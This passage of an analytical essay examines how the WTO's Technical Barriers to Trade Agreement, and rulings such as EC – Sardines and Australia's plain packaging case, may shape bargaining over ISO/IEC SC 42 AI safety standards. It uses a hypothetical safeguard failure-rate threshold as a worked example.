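# How world trade law's preference for international standards shapes AI safety standards

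## The trade rule, the standards bodies and the question

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has more than 160 member governments, administers the main treaties on international trade. One of them, the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (the TBT Agreement), took effect in 1995, when the WTO was founded. It covers the rules governments set for products, such as safety limits, labels and test requirements. A government that regulates a product must normally base its rule on the relevant international standard, if one exists, and doing so makes the rule harder for other governments to challenge.

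This part of trade law now matters for AI. The European Union has adopted a general law on AI, and two standards organisations, ISO and IEC, are publishing AI standards that other governments could use as a basis for their own laws. Legal weight may benefit a safety standard, but it also gives countries and companies a reason to resist demanding text, and the committee may agree on a standard that everyone can accept because it requires very little. Whether trade law has this effect on AI standards is an open question, and answering it requires defining some terms first.

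### Standards, technical regulations and conformity assessment

The TBT Agreement defines a "standard" more narrowly than everyday speech does, as a voluntary document, approved by a recognized body, that contains rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or for the processes and production methods related to them. One AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It prescribes how an organisation runs its processes, not how a product must perform, and companies adopt it by choice.

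A technical regulation covers the same kind of subject matter as a standard, but compliance is mandatory. The obvious AI candidate is the EU's AI Act. In 2021 the EU notified the draft to the TBT Committee, where all WTO members discuss such rules (Locks 2023, *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee*). The draft covered AI systems "embedded or not into physical products", with stricter rules for riskier systems. The Act may not qualify, because the TBT Agreement excludes services and much AI is used as an online service. By notifying the draft, the EU accepted that the agreement might apply, but this did not settle whether it does.

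A conformity assessment procedure is any procedure used, directly or indirectly, to determine whether something meets the requirements of a technical regulation or a standard. Testing, inspection and accreditation all count. In AI, one example is an outside certification body's audit of a company's management system against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard from July 2025, sets requirements for the auditors.

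A voluntary standard can become mandatory without any change to its text. Companies are free to ignore ISO/IEC 42001 today, but if a government makes compliance a condition of sale, the committee members who drafted the standard have in effect drafted a law. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, a working paper by two members of the WTO's staff, stress that the trade duties begin only when a government decides to regulate, and that no WTO member has to regulate.

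### Why trade negotiators favoured international standards

A manufacturer that sells in thirty countries with thirty different safety rules may need thirty designs and thirty sets of tests. Some of those differences protect people and others protect local firms, and outsiders often can't tell which. An international standard eases the problem in two ways. Where governments adopt it, one design and one test can serve many markets. Where a government sets a stricter rule, other countries can use the standard as a benchmark to ask whether the extra strictness is necessary. Wijkström and McDaniels put most weight on this benchmark role.

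The negotiators gave their reasons in the preamble to the TBT Agreement. They credited international standards with making production more efficient, making trade easier and helping technology move to developing countries. They also recognised that no country should be prevented from protecting health, safety or the environment "at the levels it considers appropriate", and they tried to serve both aims in the agreement.

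The preference for international standards has two main parts. Article 2.4 requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for technical regulations, with exceptions. Article 2.5 creates a rebuttable presumption that a regulation in accordance with those standards is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Together, these give an international standard a *legal premium* over any other document. Parallel duties apply to conformity assessment and, under a code of practice annexed to the agreement, to national standards bodies. A government that follows the international standard also avoids the duty to notify other members of a proposed regulation that may significantly affect trade and to take their comments into account.

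Governments do use the preference. Wijkström and McDaniels reviewed the 364 specific trade concerns (complaints about another member's measure, raised in the TBT Committee short of a formal dispute) up to November 2012. International standards came up in 129 of them, about a third. ISO featured in 30 per cent of those 129 and IEC in 12 per cent. In around 90 per cent, one government was questioning another's use or neglect of a standard. Far fewer involved a government citing a standard in its own defence. The figures are rough because the classification required judgement, some references to standards were minor, and "questioning" ranges from a polite request to an accusation of breach. Still, they suggest that governments used the preference in the committee more to challenge measures that departed from international standards than to defend measures that followed them.

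### The bodies that write AI standards

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a non-governmental organisation in Geneva, founded in 1947, with members from more than 170 countries. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, does similar work for electrical and electronic technology. In both, each country has one *national body*, such as ANSI for the United States or BSI for the United Kingdom, that represents it and casts its vote. Both publish standards on many subjects, but neither can compel anyone to use them. The two have been merging their procedures, and their joint committee for information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), announced a single rulebook to take effect on 5 October 2026.

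SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) is the joint committee's subcommittee for AI standards. ISO and IEC created it in 2017, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018. ANSI runs its secretariat. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), by September 2025 it had 49 participating member countries, 26 observer countries and more than 800 experts. About a third of the member countries were developing countries. The European Commission, Consumers International and the WTO are among the organisations ISO lists as liaisons, which can see the committee's documents.

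The committee's output has grown quickly. It had published 25 documents by February 2024, according to its chair, Diab (2024), in *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach*, and 40 by September 2025. iTeh's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, an undated page in an online catalogue of standards, puts the number at 45. The total for late 2026 is probably at least that, given that 61 projects were under way in September 2025. The main documents are:

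- on vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (AI concepts and terminology) and 23053 (a framework for describing machine-learning systems), both from 2022;
- on how organisations manage AI, ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems, 23894 on risk management, 42005 on assessing an AI system's impact on people and society, and 42006 on auditors;
- on properties of the systems, documents on controllability (2024), unwanted bias (2024) and explainability (2025), and a report on functional safety;
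- on data and testing, the 5259 series on data quality and, as BSI lists, an overview of AI testing (2025) and guidance on efficient model training (2026).

SC 42's documents differ in status. Besides full International Standards, it publishes technical specifications, for subjects on which a full standard would be premature, and technical reports. The reports provide information but contain no requirements, so they give legislators little to base a rule on. Of the eight documents SC 42 published in the year to September 2025, four were full standards, two were specifications and two were reports.

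CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their members are the national standards organisations of European countries. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Its main task is to write harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission requests in support of an EU law. A product that meets a harmonised standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that regulators presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

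That presumption, which helps a company dealing with a regulator, is easy to confuse with the one in the TBT Agreement, which helps a government dealing with another government. The two committees also have different status in trade law, because the TBT Agreement defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, and a regional body as one open to those of only some. A text that JTC 21 writes alone is therefore regional and does not carry the legal premium. SC 42 and JTC 21 do cooperate under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, and some texts pass through both.

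### How a legal advantage could weaken a text

The hypothesis is that the legal advantage of international standards raises the stakes in the committees that write them, which leads to harder bargaining and, as a result, a weaker or vaguer text.

Suppose SC 42 is drafting a standard on how well AI systems must resist attempts to get round their safeguards, and the first draft allows a failure rate of 1 per cent. One large developer's system fails 5 per cent of the time. If the standard had no legal significance, the developer could ignore it. But because trade law favours international standards, a country that copies the 1 per cent limit into its law gains protection against a trade complaint from the developer's home government. If the committee settles on 5 per cent instead, a country that still wants 1 per cent may have to justify its stricter limit at the WTO. The developer and its government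 therefore have good reason to send people to the meetings to argue for 5 per cent, or for a clause that calls for "appropriate" resistance without giving a number.

But the strict country has just as good a reason to send people and argue for 1 per cent. Higher stakes alone do not favour either side, so the hypothesis also needs a reason why opponents of a strict clause win more often than its supporters. The most likely reason is consensus. If a committee tries to satisfy every serious objection before it adopts a text, a small group can hold up a clause that a large group wants, and the committee usually moves on by softening the clause. The argument therefore depends on how far the ISO and IEC rules give objectors that power.

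Countries do disagree about how strict product rules should be. When Mexico drafted limits on lead and cadmium in glazed pottery that were tighter than those in the ISO standard, the EU objected, and Mexico replied that it wanted a higher level of health protection. China, Japan, Korea and the EU complained about US packaging rules for lithium batteries on aircraft that went beyond the standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The United States replied that ICAO had ignored relevant scientific information and produced a technically deficient standard. Wijkström and McDaniels, who describe both cases, ask how a single standard can serve peoples with different values and appetites for risk. But the battery case fits the hypothesis less well than it first appears to. ICAO decides by voting, and the United States listed the lack of consensus among its objections, so the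 standard's alleged flaws did not come from a consensus rule that gave the least willing countries a veto.

### What weak text looks like

People call the result of such bargaining the *lowest common denominator*, meaning a text weak or vague enough that no important participant opposes it. Committees can reach one in several ways, and the differences matter to anyone looking for signs of it in a standard.

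The plainest form of compromise is a low threshold, a number that even the least demanding participant already meets. It is also the easiest to detect, because a reader can compare the number with what good practice achieves. A list of options is subtler. When a committee cannot agree on one test method, it can include five and let the user choose. Each participant keeps its own method, but two products that "meet the standard" may have passed quite different tests. Vague duties use words like "appropriate" or "where feasible", which nobody objects to because everyone can read them in their own way.

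Standards that set process rules without outcomes need to be judged more carefully. They require an organisation to identify risks, document them and assign someone to review them, but let the organisation decide which risks are acceptable. Management-system standards are designed this way, so the lack of required outcomes does not prove that negotiations failed. When nobody yet knows how to measure the outcome that matters, a process rule may be the best available. But process rules fit poorly with the TBT Agreement, under which governments should regulate by product performance wherever appropriate.

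The last possibility is that no standard is adopted, because the committee gives up or never takes on the subject. A government that wants strict rules could rationally prefer this to a weak standard. Without a relevant international standard, the duty in Article 2.4 does not apply, and the government can write its own rule within the agreement's general limits. Trading partners could cite a weak standard when objecting to a stricter rule.

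### The rival view

The same incentive could work in the opposite direction. Governments and companies may put more effort into a standard that might shape law in dozens of countries than into a purely voluntary one. That could bring in better experts and more people to check the drafts, so that mistakes are caught earlier. The TBT Agreement seems to rely on something like this, since Article 2.6 requires members to play a full part, within the limits of their resources, in preparing international standards for products that they regulate or expect to regulate.

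SC 42's growth from 39 participating countries in February 2024 to 49 some nineteen months later fits this account. But a boom in AI would have drawn more countries with or without trade law, and more members bring more potential objectors as well as more expertise, so membership figures cannot show which of the two views is right. It is also possible that the engineers and officials in the meetings rarely think about the WTO, and that the legal premium changes nothing.

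Finding weak text in an AI standard would not settle the matter either. Committees wrote weak standards long before 1995, and the science of measuring AI systems is young enough to explain much of the vagueness on its own. A fair test would compare standards that have the legal advantage with similar ones that lack it, or compare the same committee's work before and after it gained the advantage. Food standards allow the second comparison. A sister treaty to the TBT Agreement, also from 1995, names the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, as one of three bodies whose standards receive the advantage. The commission had been writing voluntary texts for decades, and its texts now had legal consequences.

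## What the Article 2.5 presumption protects

Article 2.4 places a duty on governments, and Article 2.5 gives them a presumption in return. The strength of that presumption matters to the hypothesis, because companies and other governments have little reason to fight over a standard's wording if a government could defend the same law almost as easily without the presumption.

### The conditions

The second sentence of Article 2.5 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* works as a test, and a measure has to pass every step:

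1. The measure is a technical regulation.
2. The government adopted it for one of the objectives that Article 2.2 explicitly mentions: national security, preventing deceptive practices, and protecting the environment, human health or safety, or the life or health of animals and plants.
3. The measure is "in accordance with relevant international standards".

If the measure meets the conditions of Article 2.5, the panel hearing the dispute must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to international trade. The presumption is rebuttable, so the complaining government can still win by proving the opposite.

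The Article 2.5 presumption covers regulations "in accordance with" international standards, which is a stricter test than Article 2.4's requirement to use standards "as a basis for" regulations. *The Australia – Plain Packaging disputes at the WTO* (2021), a guide from the McCabe Centre, which works on law and cancer, blurs the two by describing the presumption as covering regulations "based on" an international standard. The treaty doesn't define "in accordance with", but Article 2.9 uses the phrase to compare the technical content of a regulation with that of a standard, which suggests that the two must match in substance. If SC 42 allowed an AI system's safeguards to fail against 5 per cent of attacks and a country allowed only 1 per cent, the country could hardly call its limit "in accordance with" the standard, unless SC 42 had written the 5 per cent as a minimum requirement that others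 could tighten.

### Not a presumption of legality

The Article 2.5 presumption covers only whether a standards-based regulation is an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The regulation can still breach WTO law in other ways, so people overstate the rule when they say, as they often do, that WTO law presumes standards-based rules to be lawful.

The most important of these is discrimination. Article 2.1 requires governments to treat imports no less favourably than similar domestic products, or similar products from any other country. Suppose a government copies an ISO/IEC testing standard word for word, applies it to the kinds of AI product that mostly come from abroad, and exempts comparable products that local firms make. The presumption would be no defence to a complaint under Article 2.1.

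A rule can be no stricter than necessary and still discriminate, as *US – Tuna II* shows. In that case, Mexico challenged American rules on which tuna could carry a "dolphin-safe" label, and the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal tribunal, ruled in 2012. The United States won on necessity, though not through the presumption, because Mexico's proposed alternative would have done less to inform consumers and protect dolphins, according to Law Insider's *summary of key panel ab findings*, a reposted case summary. It lost on discrimination because it had not shown that its rules were even-handed between tuna caught by setting nets on dolphins in the eastern tropical Pacific and tuna caught by other methods elsewhere, as a case note from ASIL, the American Society of International Law, explains.

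The presumption in the second sentence of Article 2.5 also has no counterpart for conformity assessment. Article 5 requires governments to base their testing and certification procedures on international guides, and forbids procedures stricter than they need for adequate confidence in a product. This matters for AI because much of the burden on a company may come from audits and tests. A country could adopt an SC 42 standard in full and still face a complaint that its approval procedure is unnecessarily strict.

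The overstatement is closer to true of the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. Under Article 3.2 of that agreement, a measure that conforms to international standards is presumed consistent with the relevant parts of both the agreement itself and the general treaty on trade in goods. The TBT Agreement gives product regulations narrower protection.

### Fundamental rights are not on the list

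Article 2.2 introduces its list of objectives with "inter alia" (among other things), so a government may pursue legitimate aims that the article does not name. The Article 2.5 presumption, however, covers only the objectives "explicitly mentioned" in that list, which does not include fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination.

The EU's AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so the gap affects it. Some rights-related rules could probably fit under a listed objective. A requirement that a diagnostic system work equally well on patients of every skin colour protects health, and a requirement that a chatbot disclose it is a machine prevents deception. A rule against bias in software that ranks job applicants is much harder to fit under any listed objective.

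Relabelling will not always work either, because the government's own description of a measure does not bind the panel. In *US – Tuna II* the WTO Appellate Body held that a panel must determine objectively what a measure is for. The text of Article 2.5 also leaves open whether the presumption would cover all of a law with mixed aims, only its safety parts or none of it.

A law whose objective is not on the list can still be legal, but the government has to defend it under the ordinary test, without the presumption. Article 2.4, however, refers to "the legitimate objectives pursued", whether or not Article 2.2 names them. A government that regulates AI to protect fundamental rights may therefore have a duty to use international standards without getting the presumption.

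Rules against AI-assisted cyberattacks or weapons development would fall under national security or human safety, so they can qualify for the presumption. If the presumption distorts negotiations at all, it should distort SC 42's work on safety and control more than its work on unwanted bias.

### The test that applies without a standard

The presumption's value depends on how hard the ordinary test is to pass. Article 2.2 forbids technical regulations that are "more trade-restrictive than necessary" to fulfil a legitimate objective, and what is necessary depends partly on the risks of not fulfilling it. The Appellate Body set out how to apply this test in *US – Tuna II* (mainly paragraphs 311 to 323) and has restated it since, most recently in 2020 in the dispute over Australia's tobacco packaging.

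According to the WTO Appellate Body in that 2020 report, the panel first identifies the regulation's objective and asks whether it is legitimate. It then weighs how much the regulation restricts trade, how much it contributes to the objective, and how grave the consequences would be if the objective were not met. In most cases the panel also compares the regulation with alternatives that the complainant proposes. An alternative defeats the regulation only if it restricts trade less, contributes at least as much to the objective and is reasonably available to the government. The panel can skip the comparison in a few situations, such as when the regulation does not restrict trade, or when it restricts trade and contributes nothing to the objective.

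This test favours the regulating government in two ways. The complainant bears the burden of proof, and the panel accepts the level of protection the government has chosen when it asks whether an alternative would protect as well.

If no international standard existed and the developer's home government challenged the 1 per cent limit, it could not win by proposing a 5 per cent limit, because that would let more attacks succeed and so contribute less to safety. It would have to show that the 1 per cent limit makes no difference to safety, or find another measure that protects people equally well and restricts trade less, such as a cheaper test that catches the same failures. Either would be hard to do, even though the regulating country has no ISO/IEC standard to rely on. If SC 42 had adopted the 5 per cent figure, the complainant could add a claim under Article 2.4, but the analysis under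 Article 2.2 would be much the same.

### Australia's plain packaging

Australia tested the presumption in what was then the largest WTO dispute by number of participants. It passed a law in 2011 that banned logos and brand imagery from tobacco packs. From December 2012, packs on sale had to be a matt, drab dark brown, with the brand name in a standard typeface no larger than 14 points. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia took their complaints to a panel, claiming among other things that the law was more trade-restrictive than necessary.

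Australia invoked Article 2.5, citing as its international standards two sets of guidelines under the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control that recommended plain packaging. Raja (2018), in *Australia's tobacco plain packaging not WTO-illegal, says WTO*, reports Australia's argument that the panel had to presume the law was not an unnecessary obstacle to trade because it followed the guidelines, and that the complainants had not rebutted this presumption.

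In its June 2018 report, the panel rejected this argument because the guidelines were not "for common and repeated use", one of the TBT Agreement's requirements for a standard. According to the McCabe Centre, the panel reasoned that the guidelines described ways for countries to carry out their obligations under the tobacco treaty. Two countries could both follow them and end up with different packs, so the guidelines did not aim at the "maximum degree of order" across countries that a standard is meant to bring.

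Australia won anyway. The panel found that public health was a legitimate objective, that plain packaging contributed meaningfully to it, and that the consequences of failing to reduce smoking were particularly grave. The complainants had proposed four alternatives: a minimum purchasing age of 21 instead of 18, higher taxes, better public information campaigns and official vetting of pack designs before sale. The panel found that none would do as much for public health as plain packaging did within Australia's wider tobacco policy.

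Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed, and the Appellate Body upheld the result in June 2020. It had lacked the members to hear new appeals since December 2019, but it completed this one. The WTO's one-page case summary, *Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging*, records that the Appellate Body found the panel wrong to conclude that the alternatives could not contribute as much as plain packaging. This did not change the outcome, because the alternatives were no less trade-restrictive. Plain packaging restricted trade by reducing smoking, and Australia imported all its tobacco, so any other policy that cut smoking by the same amount would have cut imports equally.

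This last argument would help an AI regulator less, because a rule on how well a system must resist attacks does not work by shrinking the market for AI. It restricts trade by adding testing and redesign costs and by keeping out products that fail, so a complainant has more room to propose something equally safe and less burdensome. However, the panel was not persuaded that complying with the packaging law cost enough to limit trade, particularly as companies bore most of the cost only once. AI developers could make a better case, since they may have to test each new version.

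Nobody appealed the panel's finding on Article 2.5, so its reading of "common and repeated use" has only a panel's authority. Still, that reading could matter for vaguely drafted AI standards. If a standard calls for "appropriate" safeguards and leaves each country to decide what they are, a panel might find it, like the tobacco guidelines, too open-ended to be a standard. A government could not then claim the presumption by following the text, and its trading partners could not cite Article 2.4 against a stricter rule. The tobacco guidelines explained how to carry out a treaty, while ISO and IEC write their standards for companies everywhere to use. A panel would therefore probably be more reluctant to deny that an ISO/IEC document is a standard, though weak common content would weaken the argument for treating it as one.

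### How much the presumption adds

Australia won without the presumption, which may add nothing in legal form. The complainant already has to prove that a regulation is more trade-restrictive than necessary, and that proof would also rebut a presumption that the regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The panel noted that the burden of proof stayed on the complainants after Australia's argument about standards failed.

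However, WTO adjudicators try to read treaties so that every clause has some effect, and the view just described would give the second sentence of Article 2.5 almost none. A panel could give it effect by asking the complainant for stronger evidence, or by letting the government rely on the standard until the complainant discredits it. A complainant might do that by showing that the standard rests on outdated science, and in AI the science could become outdated quickly.

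Either reading would save the government some work. In an ordinary case, it needs evidence. The McCabe Centre quotes the Appellate Body as saying that if the government presents credible evidence that its measure makes some contribution to its objective, the panel must reject a claim that it makes none. Australia could do this because it had a large body of research on how packaging affects smokers. A small country with few AI specialists would find it harder to assemble comparable evidence, and an international standard could take its place. The presumption is probably worth most to such countries.

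Even this benefit is partly available without the presumption. The panel found that the tobacco guidelines were not a standard, but it still used them, and the treaty behind them, to help establish that packaging is a form of promotion and that tobacco policies work best in combination. Raja quotes the panel's view that it had "no basis to dismiss" their relevance just because they were not a standard. A country could likewise cite an ISO/IEC document as evidence that its AI rule has a sound basis, whether or not the document met the TBT Agreement's definition of a standard. It might also cite a well-supported European standard, so it would not depend on SC 42 alone. A text endorsed by only one region would presumably carry less weight, though, than a treaty with 180 parties.

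The ordinary test also suits new fields because it does not require years of results from an earlier rule, which an AI regulator could seldom offer. The Appellate Body accepted that the panel could give more weight to research from before the packaging law took effect than to the limited data from afterwards. Panels may also rely on projections and on reasoning supported by evidence.

Even if the panel had accepted the guidelines as a standard, the presumption would have applied to only one of the ten claims against Australia, the one under Article 2.2, and the complainants could have tried to rebut it. Australia would still have had to defend itself on the other nine, which concerned trademarks, related intellectual property rules and marks of origin. The presumption might have shortened the case, which began when Honduras requested consultations in April 2012 and ended in June 2020.

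No respondent appears to have won a WTO dispute on the strength of the presumption. The European Communities lost the best-known case on international standards, over sardines, under Article 2.4. The United States passed the necessity test in *US – Tuna II* on the ordinary analysis. Australia did rely on the presumption, but that argument failed and it too won on the ordinary analysis. This record could be misleading, because a presumption that worked well would discourage complaints. But Wijkström and McDaniels found a similar pattern in the TBT Committee, where governments cite international standards far more often to question other countries' rules than to defend their own.

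A government that follows an international standard mainly gains lower costs of defence and some protection against one type of claim. These benefits are modest, and alone they give a well-advised company little reason to spend heavily on weakening an SC 42 draft. The incentive would be stronger if officials and companies believed the popular view that following an ISO standard makes a law safe from challenge. They would then bargain over the text as if the benefits were large, whatever a panel would later decide.

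## The duty to use international standards: the Sardines case

The Article 2.5 presumption gives modest help to a government that follows an international standard, while a government that does not can lose a dispute under Article 2.4. The European Communities, as the EU was then called at the WTO, lost one over tinned fish in 2002. The Appellate Body's ruling, *EC – Sardines*, is still the leading account of what Article 2.4 requires. It bears on which kinds of wording in an SC 42 standard would restrict a government that wants a stricter AI law.

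### The text of Article 2.4

Article 2.4 applies when a government needs a technical regulation and "relevant international standards exist or their completion is imminent". The government must use those standards, "or the relevant parts of them", as a basis for its regulation unless they would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for achieving its legitimate objectives. The treaty lists fundamental climatic or geographical factors and fundamental technological problems as example reasons, but others can count too.

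A complainant can win under Article 2.4 alone, without showing that the regulation restricts trade more than necessary. In Sardines, the panel ruled for Peru under Article 2.4 and never reached Peru's claims about necessity and discrimination.

### Peru's fish and the Codex standard

A 1989 European regulation reserved the name "preserved sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru exported tins of *Sardinops sagax*, a fish of a related genus found off the Pacific coast of South America. The regulation barred Peruvian exporters from using the word "sardines" on tins sold in Europe, even in a phrase such as "Peruvian sardines".

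The international standard was less strict than the European rule. According to the WTO Appellate Body's report *European Communities* (2002), Codex adopted its standard for canned sardines, Codex Stan 94, in 1978. The standard covers 21 species. Like the European rule, it reserves the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, but it allows the other 20 species to be sold as "X sardines", where X is a country, a geographic area, the species or its common name, provided that the label does not mislead consumers.

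The European side argued that the last of these options, the common name, stood by itself, so a country could insist on a name without the word "sardines". An earlier draft had indeed listed the common name separately, but the drafters merged the two options at the final step of the Codex procedure, where only editorial changes were allowed. The Appellate Body read the adopted text instead, relying partly on the equally authentic French version. The French lacks a comma that the English has and plainly puts all four options after the word "sardines". The late change to the draft thus helped to decide a trade dispute 24 years later, which shows that the drafting details of a voluntary standard can matter.

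### Laws already in force

Both the European regulation and the Codex standard were older than the TBT Agreement. The European Communities argued that Article 2.4 covers only the preparation and adoption of regulations, and that it had completed those steps before 1995.

The Appellate Body disagreed. Article 2.4 refers in the present tense to standards that "exist" and contains no exemption for older laws. The Appellate Body would have expected the negotiators to say so if they had wanted to exempt the very large number of regulations already in force. The judges also agreed with the panel that the European reading would let governments avoid international standards "simply by enacting preemptive measures".

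This holding matters for AI because many countries may legislate before the standards are ready. If a country passes an AI testing law in 2027 and SC 42 publishes a standard on the same subject in 2030, the country has to compare its law with the new standard. In 2024 a panel confirmed that governments have an "ongoing obligation" to reassess their regulations when international bodies adopt or revise standards. On this point the law supports the hypothesis, because a developer that loses the argument in a national parliament gets another chance in the standards committee, and a strict country cannot avoid the committee by moving first.

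### Standards adopted without consensus

The European Communities also argued that only a standard adopted by consensus could trigger the duty. The treaty's explanatory note on the word "standard" says that the international standards community works by consensus, then adds that the agreement "covers also documents that are not based on consensus". The European Communities read the second statement as referring to documents from other kinds of bodies.

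The Appellate Body read both sentences as being about international standards. The treaty's definition of a standard omits the consensus requirement found in an ISO/IEC guide from which the negotiators had borrowed most of their vocabulary, so the Appellate Body concluded that they had dropped it on purpose. In any case, nobody had shown that Codex adopted the sardine standard without consensus in 1978, and the report of the meeting mentions no vote.

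A government can therefore have a duty to use a standard it voted against. The judges added that standards bodies may still require consensus. Trade law does not oblige ISO and IEC to give objectors a veto, so any veto in SC 42 must come from ISO and IEC's own rules and practices.

### What "as a basis for" means

The central dispute was over what it means to use a standard "as a basis for" a regulation. The European Communities pointed out that its regulation reflected the part of the Codex standard that reserves the plain name "sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*. It argued that a "rational relationship" between the regulation and the standard was enough.

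The Appellate Body had dealt with a similar phrase in *EC – Hormones*, a dispute over European restrictions on hormone-treated meat. The food safety agreement requires governments to base their measures on international standards. The judges held that "based on" does not mean "conform to", and that one thing is based on another if it is "founded" or "built" on it or supported by it. On this view, a law can start from a standard and go further. In *EC – Sardines*, they found this approach relevant to Article 2.4 but left open whether the two phrases mean exactly the same thing.

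The Appellate Body then made two points that limit a government's discretion. The first is that a government must use all the parts of a standard that relate to the challenged requirement, not just the ones it likes. The European side argued that its rule dealt only with *Sardina pilchardus*, so the "X sardines" clause was irrelevant to it. The Appellate Body compared this to claiming that a minimum driving age of 16 has nothing to do with people under 16.

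The judges looked up dictionary definitions of "basis", such as "principal constituent" and "determining principle", and inferred that there must be "a very strong and very close relationship" between the standard and the regulation. They rejected the "rational relationship" test because nothing in the treaty supported it.

But the judges did not apply the demanding version. They said they had no need to define the relationship in general because, "at a minimum", a regulation that contradicts a standard cannot be based on it. The European regulation prohibited what Codex allowed, and the judges decided the case on the ground that the two were "manifestly contradictory".

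Under the ruling, a regulation that contradicts the standard fails and one that copies it passes, but nobody knows quite how panels would treat a regulation that adds requirements on matters the standard does not cover. Most strict AI laws would probably be of this kind.

### Who has to prove what

The panel had required the European Communities to prove that the Codex standard would not achieve Europe's objectives. The Appellate Body reversed this and held that Peru, as the complainant, had to prove that Europe had not used the standard as a basis and that the standard was effective and appropriate for those objectives. A standard is effective if it can achieve the objective, and appropriate if its nature suits the purpose. Maidana-Eletti (2014), in *International Food Standards and WTO Law*, describes the respondent as having to show that it used the standard, but the Appellate Body put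 the burden of proof on the complainant for that question too.

Peru worried that a complainant might be unable to find out what a foreign regulation was for. The Appellate Body answered that governments must explain their regulations on request and keep an enquiry point for questions from abroad, and that more information comes out during a dispute. It also presumed that governments would answer in good faith.

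This allocation of the burden helps strict regulators, but the European Communities still lost. Their stated objectives were market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition, which Peru accepted as legitimate. All three depended on the claim that European consumers took "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*, so that a tin of "Peruvian sardines" could mislead them. The panel did not find that claim established for most member states, and it thought consumers could tell the fish apart by a label naming the country or species. The Appellate Body left these findings in place.

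The Appellate Body's reasoning is open to criticism. It moved the burden of proof to Peru, but still relied on the panel's finding that something "has not been established", which sounds like a failure of proof on the European side. In the Appellate Body's defence, the panel had also concluded that Peru's own evidence was sufficient, whoever bore the burden. Even so, the formal rule that the complainant bears the burden gives little comfort to a government with thin evidence. AI regulators will often have thin evidence, as they may have to act before anyone has measured how well a standard works.

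The two sides agreed on a deadline for Europe to comply, then extended it to 1 July 2003, according to *Trade Description of Sardines*, a case page from the US trade representative's office. They announced a settlement that month.

### The Codex labelling standard in *US – COOL*

Nine years after *EC – Sardines*, a panel showed how easily the exception can work in a regulator's favour. The United States required shops to label beef and pork with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Mexico argued that the United States should have used Codex's general standard for labelling packaged food instead. According to the WTO panel report, *United States* (2011), the United States did not dispute that it had departed from that standard. The panel assumed, without deciding, that the standard was relevant and moved directly to whether it was effective and appropriate.

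The United States argued that the Codex standard appeared to assign a product to the country where it was last substantially transformed. Meat from an animal raised abroad and slaughtered in the United States soon after arrival could then carry an American label. Mexico called this an extreme example, since Mexican cattle put on 70 per cent of their weight in the United States. The panel sided with the United States and found the standard inappropriate because it could not convey the exact information that the government wanted consumers to have, according to the WTO's one-page case summary, *US* (2021).

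The panel judged the standard against the aim the United States had declared, which the American labels themselves did not fully achieve. Elsewhere in its report, it criticised the labels as confusing and often inaccurate. (The Appellate Body later reversed the panel's conclusion that the labels therefore breached Article 2.2, but upheld a finding of discrimination against imported livestock.) A government that defines its objective precisely can evidently make a general international standard look unsuitable, even if its own rule is imperfect.

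The panel in *US – COOL* recalled the sardines panel's warning that if a government could create consumer expectations by regulating, and then justify the regulation by those expectations, the trade barrier would be "self-justifying". The same concern would arise if a country defined the aim of its AI law as "compliance with our threshold". Only its own standard could meet that aim, so a panel would probably want a reason for the threshold.

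### A worked example: a testing threshold

Suppose a country requires developers to test certain AI systems before release and bans any system whose safeguards fail against more than 1 per cent of the attacks on a set list. Suppose also that the law is a technical regulation and that an SC 42 document counts as an international standard. If another government complains under Article 2.4, the outcome depends on the wording of that document.

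**The standard does not address thresholds.** The nearest precedent is a dispute about palm oil. The EU limited how much some biofuels could count towards its renewable energy targets, and planned to reduce that amount to zero. It was concerned that growing fuel crops pushes food farming into forests and peatland elsewhere, an effect known as indirect land-use change. Malaysia argued that counting this effect contradicted four ISO standards on environmental assessment, carbon footprints and bioenergy, which leave it out of their calculations.

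In *European Union and Certain Member States* (2024), the WTO panel rejected the claim. It held that a "relevant" standard must address the challenged requirement itself, and that sharing a product or general subject is not enough. The four standards did not cover indirect land-use change, so they were not relevant to a rule about it.

Malaysia's best evidence was a note in one of the standards that indirect land-use change "should be included" in carbon footprint studies "once an internationally agreed procedure exists". Malaysia read this as a ban on including it sooner. The panel replied that, to mean this, the sentence would need "only" before "once" and "shall" in place of "should". It added that ISO's drafting rules do not allow requirements in notes. AI committees could easily write a similar note, for example that numerical limits should follow once experts agree on how to measure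 failures. On the panel's reasoning, such a note would not stop a country from setting a limit before they agree.

If the international standard does not address the issue, the complaint about the 1 per cent limit should fail at the first step. The country would still have to comply with the rest of the agreement. In the palm oil case, the EU did not breach Article 2.4, but the WTO panel found that it had administered its rule in a discriminatory way and had failed to notify other members of the proposal.

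**The standard requires only a documented process.** It might tell developers to test before release, record the results and have a named manager approve them, without specifying what results are required. The complainant would first have to show that the standard is relevant. Under the palm oil panel's narrow approach it may not be, because the complaint is about the numerical limit and the standard has none.

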